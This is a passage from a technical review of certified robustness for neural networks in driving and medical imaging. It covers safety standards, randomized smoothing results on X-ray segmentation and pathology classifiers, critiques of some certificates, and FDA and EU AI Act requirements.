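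The steering study has a second kind of gap. In fog and at night, the arterial network with mixed training stayed in its lane but had no certificate. A tighter proof would not certify it, because it can exceed the steering limit within the set of changes that the verifier examined. That set includes weather that does not occur on real roads. For pixel noise the problem is usually the reverse, because the set leaves out almost everything that happens on a road.

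### What the standards ask

Testing alone can hardly show that a car is safe enough. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation that proving an improvement on a road with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres would take about 6.6 billion kilometres of test driving. Manufacturers therefore assemble a safety case, a structured argument that draws on many kinds of evidence. Several standards describe what a safety case should address.

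ISO 26262 (2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. A perception network can also cause an accident when nothing has broken, and ISO 21448 (2022) covers such hazards, including those caused by the limits of sensors and machine learning. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) notes that neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks. The paper does, however, count robustness among the subjects that ISO 21448 covers. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, explicitly names lack of robustness and recommends redundancy, robustness testing and additional training data made by altering existing images.

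ISO/IEC TR 24029 describes ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. A second part, which ISO published in 2023, explains how to use formal methods to do this. Nothing in Pavlitska and colleagues' account suggests that ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 or ISO/IEC 24029 obliges a manufacturer to prove robustness mathematically, so test results can serve as evidence. Under the American standard UL 4600, every safety claim needs a rigorous justification, and a certificate could form part of one.

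The hazard analysis in ISO 26262 rates each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs and whether the driver could still control the car. Pavlitska and colleagues apply this analysis to an attack that makes a network misclassify an object. They give the worst rating for control because a car at the higher levels of automation has no driver to take over. A certificate can help show that one cause of such an error is impossible within a stated radius, but it does not provide any of the three ratings. Ghalan and colleagues say their own certificates can support a safety case but cannot replace it or serve as approval for a vehicle to drive on the road.

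## Certified segmentation and diagnosis in medical imaging

A car with eight cameras has to process hundreds of frames a second, but a hospital can often wait seconds or even minutes for a computer to analyse a scan. The computing time that randomized smoothing needs is therefore much less of a problem in medicine than on the road. The harder problem is that medical findings can be so faint that a small perturbation hides them.

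### The first certified baseline

Medical segmentation networks outline organs or lesions. Laousy, Araujo and colleagues published the first certified results for these networks in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023). They used the method used for street scenes, with 100 noisy copies of each image, a vote threshold of 0.75 and the same denoiser, a diffusion model trained on ordinary photographs. Noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 give l2 radii of 0.17, 0.34 and 0.67.

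They tested the method on five public datasets. Three contain chest X-rays (JSRT with 247 images, Montgomery with 138 and Shenzhen with 662), one has 2,694 photographs of skin lesions, and one has 612 colonoscopy images. A fifth of each dataset served as the test set, so the JSRT test set has only about 49 X-rays.

The usual measure in this field is the Dice score. If P is the set of pixels that the network assigns to a structure and T is the set that truly belongs to it,

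Dice = 2 × |P ∩ T| / (|P| + |T|).

The score is 1 for a perfect outline and 0 if the two sets don't overlap. Unlike pixel accuracy, it doesn't count the large background that every network labels correctly.

The table shows certified Dice scores on JSRT for ResUNet++, the most robust of three segmentation networks. The last column is the share of the image's pixels on which the program abstained.

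| l2 radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles | Abstaining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 5 |
| 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 8 |
| 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 12 |

On skin lesions, the same network's certified Dice score was 0.85, 0.83 and 0.77 at the three radii.

Without the denoiser, SegCertify did slightly better on the X-rays at radius 0.17, but its scores fell almost to zero at 0.67. This comparison favours the denoiser, because the SegCertify network had trained only on noise of 0.25 and was tested with four times as much at the largest radius. Training on noise also lowered the network's Dice score on unaltered images, from 0.97 to 0.91 for lungs and from 0.93 to 0.84 for clavicles.

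The large pretrained denoiser also worked better than smaller ones that Laousy and colleagues trained on the JSRT images. Those smaller denoisers had fewer than 200 training images, so the large one's advantage may come more from pretraining than from size. The segmentation network mattered too. On the Shenzhen X-rays at radius 0.67, the classic U-Net had a certified Dice score of 0.89, while DeepLabV2 scored 0.04.

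### How abstentions affect the score

Laousy and colleagues exclude pixels on which the program abstains from the certified Dice score. Suppose a lesion covers 100 pixels. The program certifies 60 of them as lesion and 10 as healthy, and abstains on 30. Outside the lesion, it certifies 10 healthy pixels as lesion and abstains on 30. Without the abstentions, 70 pixels of true lesion and 70 of predicted lesion remain, with an overlap of 60, so the score is 2 × 60 / (70 + 70), or 0.86.

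But an attacker may be able to change the abstaining pixels. In the worst case, the 30 inside the lesion are labeled healthy and the 30 outside are labeled lesion. The predicted area is then 100 pixels with an overlap of 60, and the Dice score is 0.60. A certified Dice score that leaves out abstentions is therefore not a lower bound on the Dice score under attack. A program could score 1.0 by certifying a single lesion pixel and abstaining on the other 99, as long as it certified no healthy pixel as lesion.

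The score has to be read alongside the abstention rate, but that rate is an average over the whole image. If a structure covers 3 per cent of an X-ray, an abstention rate of 5 per cent could mean that the model abstained on the entire structure.

For lesions, a bound on the share of missed pixels may be more useful. Massena and colleagues compute this bound from their Lipschitz certificates by counting only the pixels of the true lesion that an attack could change.

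### Small structures and faint lesions

The clavicle results support the concern that noise hides small structures. As the radius increased from 0.17 to 0.67, the certified Dice score fell by 0.05 for the lungs and by 0.50 for the clavicles. U-Net and DeepLabV2 showed the same pattern, with clavicle scores of 0.23 and 0.20 at the largest radius. The denoiser's resolution of 256 by 256 pixels may explain some of the initial loss, since the X-rays are 512 by 512, but it can't explain the later decline because it was the same at every noise level.

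Clavicles are healthy bones with a predictable position, so segmenting them only partly tests how well a method would handle lesions. Researchers originally assembled the JSRT dataset to study how well radiologists detect lung nodules, but Laousy and colleagues segmented only the lungs, heart and clavicles. Certified segmentation worked well on the skin lesions in their study, which suggests that disease itself is not what makes the task difficult, and size and contrast seem to matter more.

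A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a lesion in a greyscale image covers k pixels and differs from the healthy tissue around it by c at each one. Erasing it takes an l2 perturbation of size

c × √k.

The L2 distance between an image with a lesion and the same image with the lesion erased is the lesion's contrast times the square root of its area in pixels. For a lesion of 10 by 10 pixels with a contrast of 0.05, or about 13 steps of an 8-bit image, the distance is 0.5. A classifier that labels both images correctly must change its answer somewhere between them, so the two certified radii can total at most 0.5. If they are equal, each can be up to 0.25, which is enough for a certificate at 0.17 but not at 0.34. For a lung area of 50,000 pixels with a contrast of 0.3, the distance is 67, about a hundred times the largest radius that Laousy and colleagues tested.

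This limit applies to every l2 certificate, including those from Lipschitz networks. More noise does not necessarily make the limit worse. An ideal detector, given the lesion's shape and position, would correctly classify a share Φ(0.25/σ) of the noisy copies, so its certified radius would be 0.25 at any noise level σ. Real networks must first locate the lesion, which is harder with more noise.

The number of copies also limits certification. At σ = 0.25, the ideal detector is right on 84 per cent of the copies, above the threshold of 0.75. But with only 100 copies of a 512 by 512 image, SegCertify's correction for testing many pixels initially requires about 97 copies to agree, so the program would usually abstain. Around 700 copies would be enough. In a separate study of medical classifiers, smoothing with a diffusion denoiser took 4 minutes and 40 seconds for 10,000 copies on an A100 graphics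 card. At that rate, 700 copies would take about 20 seconds, which is too slow for a car but acceptable for most X-rays.

Three-dimensional scans require even more computation. A CT scan of 200 slices, each 512 by 512, contains 52 million values. The statistical correction raises the minimum number of copies only from 68 for one slice to 86 for the whole volume. But 100 copies of every slice require 20,000 runs of the denoiser and the segmentation network, and processing slices separately ignores information from neighbouring slices. Laousy and colleagues left three-dimensional images to future work.

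### Certified diagnosis with vision-language models

The timing comes from *PromptSmooth*, a 2024 method by Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues for classifiers that compare images with text. Such a model turns the image and a description of each possible diagnosis into lists of numbers, then picks the description whose list is closest to the image's. These models learn from many pairs of images and captions, but they usually do badly on noisy images. Retraining them would require large medical datasets, which are often private.

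PromptSmooth keeps the whole network fixed and learns only a few artificial words to add to the descriptions. The few-shot version learns them from noisy copies of 16 labelled images per class, which takes 40 seconds. The zero-shot version adjusts them for each new, unlabelled image so that the model gives confident and consistent answers across 100 noisy copies. Hussein and colleagues also combined the two versions. Certifying each image then uses 10,000 more noisy copies and takes 1.9 seconds.

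The next table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, on 500 colon tissue images from nine classes. All the methods use PLIP, a model pretrained on pathology images.

| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLIP without changes | 38.2 | 20.8 | 11.0 |
| Diffusion denoiser | 49.0 | 41.0 | 26.0 |
| Few-shot prompts | 67.6 | 52.2 | 26.4 |
| Zero-shot prompts | 49.0 | 29.0 | 28.6 |
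| Both kinds of prompt | 81.0 | 74.8 | 48.4 |

Medical pretraining alone was not enough. The unchanged model scored 11 per cent at radius 1, about what it would get by always giving the same answer. Prompts trained on unaltered images did not help at radius 0.5, where they certified 16.4 per cent. Most of the benefit came from training to tolerate noise, as it did when Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers on denoised CIFAR-10 images.

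The last two rows of the table have a more serious problem. The proof behind randomized smoothing assumes that the original and attacked images go through the same base classifier. Zero-shot prompts depend on the image, so an attacked image would produce different prompts and therefore a different classifier. The certificate covers the classifier tuned on the original image, but not the complete system that would process the attacked one. Few-shot prompts are fixed before testing, so their certificates don't have this flaw.

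The tuning may also inflate the certified radii. It rewards agreement between noisy copies whether or not the answer is right, and greater agreement gives a larger radius. On a three-class set of chest X-rays, zero-shot prompts had a certified accuracy of 33.4 per cent at radius 0.25 and 33.2 per cent at 0.75. If the classes are equally common, a program that always gave the same diagnosis would score about 33.3 per cent at any radius.

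Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) later reported higher figures in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, but their proof is doubtful. They add random noise inside a Lipschitz network called HyCAS. At radius 1, they report a certified accuracy of 38.5 per cent on skin lesions and 41.4 per cent on chest X-rays, several points above earlier smoothing methods. They prove that each block of the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, then state the same bound for a stack of these blocks. But the bounds multiply when blocks are stacked, so the proven bound for ten blocks is 1,024, and the certified radius would be 512 times smaller than their formula gives.

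Ordinary smoothing could provide a separate proof, but it does not seem to explain all the reported figures. HyCAS reportedly certifies 8.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2 with noise of 0.25. To certify even one image at that radius and noise level, with the usual error rate of 0.1 per cent, smoothing would need about 10¹⁶ noisy copies of the image, all classified the same way.

Models that write answers to medical questions are much larger. Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMed-R1*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on about 71,000 image and question pairs from eight kinds of medical imaging. After ordinary fine-tuning, it answered about 95 per cent of the questions correctly on unaltered images and 25 per cent under attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 84 per cent. Size made little difference before fine-tuning, when the 4-billion-parameter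 model scored 59.5 per cent under the same attack and a related 8-billion-parameter model scored 57.8 per cent.

Pramana and colleagues describe how to certify the model with smoothing, but their robustness figures come from attacks, and they say certification takes a lot of computation for models of this size. If each answer took one second, 10,000 noisy copies would take almost three hours. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, conclude that a hundredth or even a thousandth of the usual number of copies can be enough, with little loss. A hundred copies would take under two minutes, but at noise level 0.5 they can't certify a radius above 0.75.

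An image certificate also does not cover changes to the text prompt. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning, for example by reversing the order of the answers, could change a medical model's score by up to 20 points.

### Certifying confidence

A doctor might act on a program's diagnosis only if the program reports high confidence. The confidence is well calibrated if, for example, diagnoses given with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. An attack can distort the confidence without changing the diagnosis, so an ordinary certificate, which covers only the diagnosis, does not protect the confidence.

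In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) try to bound this distortion. They group predictions by confidence and, for each group, add up the calibration error on unaltered images, an allowance for the small sample, and the largest change in confidence that an attack of size R could cause. They estimate that change as R times the gradient of the confidence at each image.

The result is an estimate, not a strict certificate, because the gradient measures how fast the confidence changes at the image itself, and the confidence may change faster elsewhere in the ball. The allowance for sampling also does not cover any drop in accuracy from the attack. On eight medical datasets at an l2 radius of 0.1, the bound held for 90 to 99 per cent of the groups, so some real attacks exceeded it. Three sizes of vision transformer gave similar results. On three sets of abdominal CT images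 whose training and test data differ, the bound failed much more often. For another network, ResNet-18, it held for only 23 to 57 per cent of the groups.

### Verification without noise

Certified medical imaging is a small field, and most work in it uses smoothing. In their October 2026 review of earlier work in the field, Fillioux and colleagues name only Laousy and colleagues' study and PromptSmooth. Exact verification is even rarer, though *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a paper on verifying medical imaging networks in parallel.

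Reachability analysis, a related approach, calculates a set that contains every output the network can produce for a given set of inputs, then checks that set for wrong answers. In 2021, Tran and co-workers applied it to small segmentation networks that label handwritten digits. MedMNIST, the collection that Fillioux and colleagues used, originally consisted of 28 by 28 pixel images. These have fewer values than a CIFAR-10 picture, so current verifiers could probably handle small networks trained on them. A 512 by 512 X-ray has 262,144 values, more than any of the image benchmarks described from the 2025 verification competition, and a segmentation network adds a separate property to verify for every pixel.

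As with road scenes, verification may be more useful for changes that a few numbers can describe. If a scanner setting changes brightness and contrast, each pixel value x becomes ax + b, and dividing the ranges of a and b into 16 parts each gives only 256 cases to check. MRI scanners also produce smooth variations in brightness across an image. A quadratic formula for these variations in two dimensions has six coefficients, and dividing each range into 16 parts would give almost 17 million cases, so verification would require tight bounds over much larger parts of each range.

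### Scanners, hospitals and attackers

In clinics, changes of scanner, hospital or imaging protocol cause failures more often than attacks do. Like fog or glare on the road, these changes usually lie far outside a certified ball. Even brightening every pixel of a 512 by 512 X-ray by one 8-bit step moves the image three times as far as the largest radius in Laousy and colleagues' study. A new hospital may also have different patients, which can't be represented as a perturbation of an existing image.

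Larger models don't reliably solve this problem. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes evidence that many large pathology models encode which medical centre an image came from more strongly than the biology it shows. It also cites H0-mini, a smaller model distilled from a larger one, which was more robust than larger models to changes in staining and scanning. Testing on images from other hospitals can reveal failures that a certificate on the original hospital's images would miss.

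In 2019, Finlayson and co-workers argued in *Science* that medical billing creates incentives for fraud. For example, if an insurer uses a program to decide from an image whether to pay for a procedure, a dishonest clinic could add invisible noise to get the answer it wants. A certificate would help if the noise stayed within the certified radius, but not if the clinic submitted another patient's image.

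An intruder in a hospital network could alter the scans themselves. Also in 2019, Mirsky and co-workers showed that a program could add convincing lung tumours to CT scans or remove real ones. A network that correctly reads an altered scan would still mislead the doctor. Digital signatures that detect any change after the scan leaves the machine would address this attack more directly than a robustness certificate.

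### What the FDA and the EU ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance in January 2025 on what manufacturers should submit for devices that use AI. It recommends testing on data that represent the intended patients and clinical sites, reporting results for relevant subgroups, and planning how to monitor performance after sale. Its cybersecurity section lists inputs crafted to deceive a model as a possible threat, but the guidance does not ask for a mathematical proof of robustness. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but since March 2023 US law has required manufacturers of internet-connected devices to submit plans for handling security vulnerabilities.

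Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through redundancy or backup plans. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The article does not prescribe a method, so a certificate could serve as evidence but is not compulsory.

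An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk under the Act if the device needs an independent conformity assessment. The duties for such systems were originally due to apply in August 2027. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amendment had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

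Software updates would complicate the use of certificates under either system. A manufacturer can have the FDA review a plan for future changes to a model in advance, and then make those changes without a new application. But a certificate applies only to the exact network the program checked, so the manufacturer would have to repeat the certification after each retraining.
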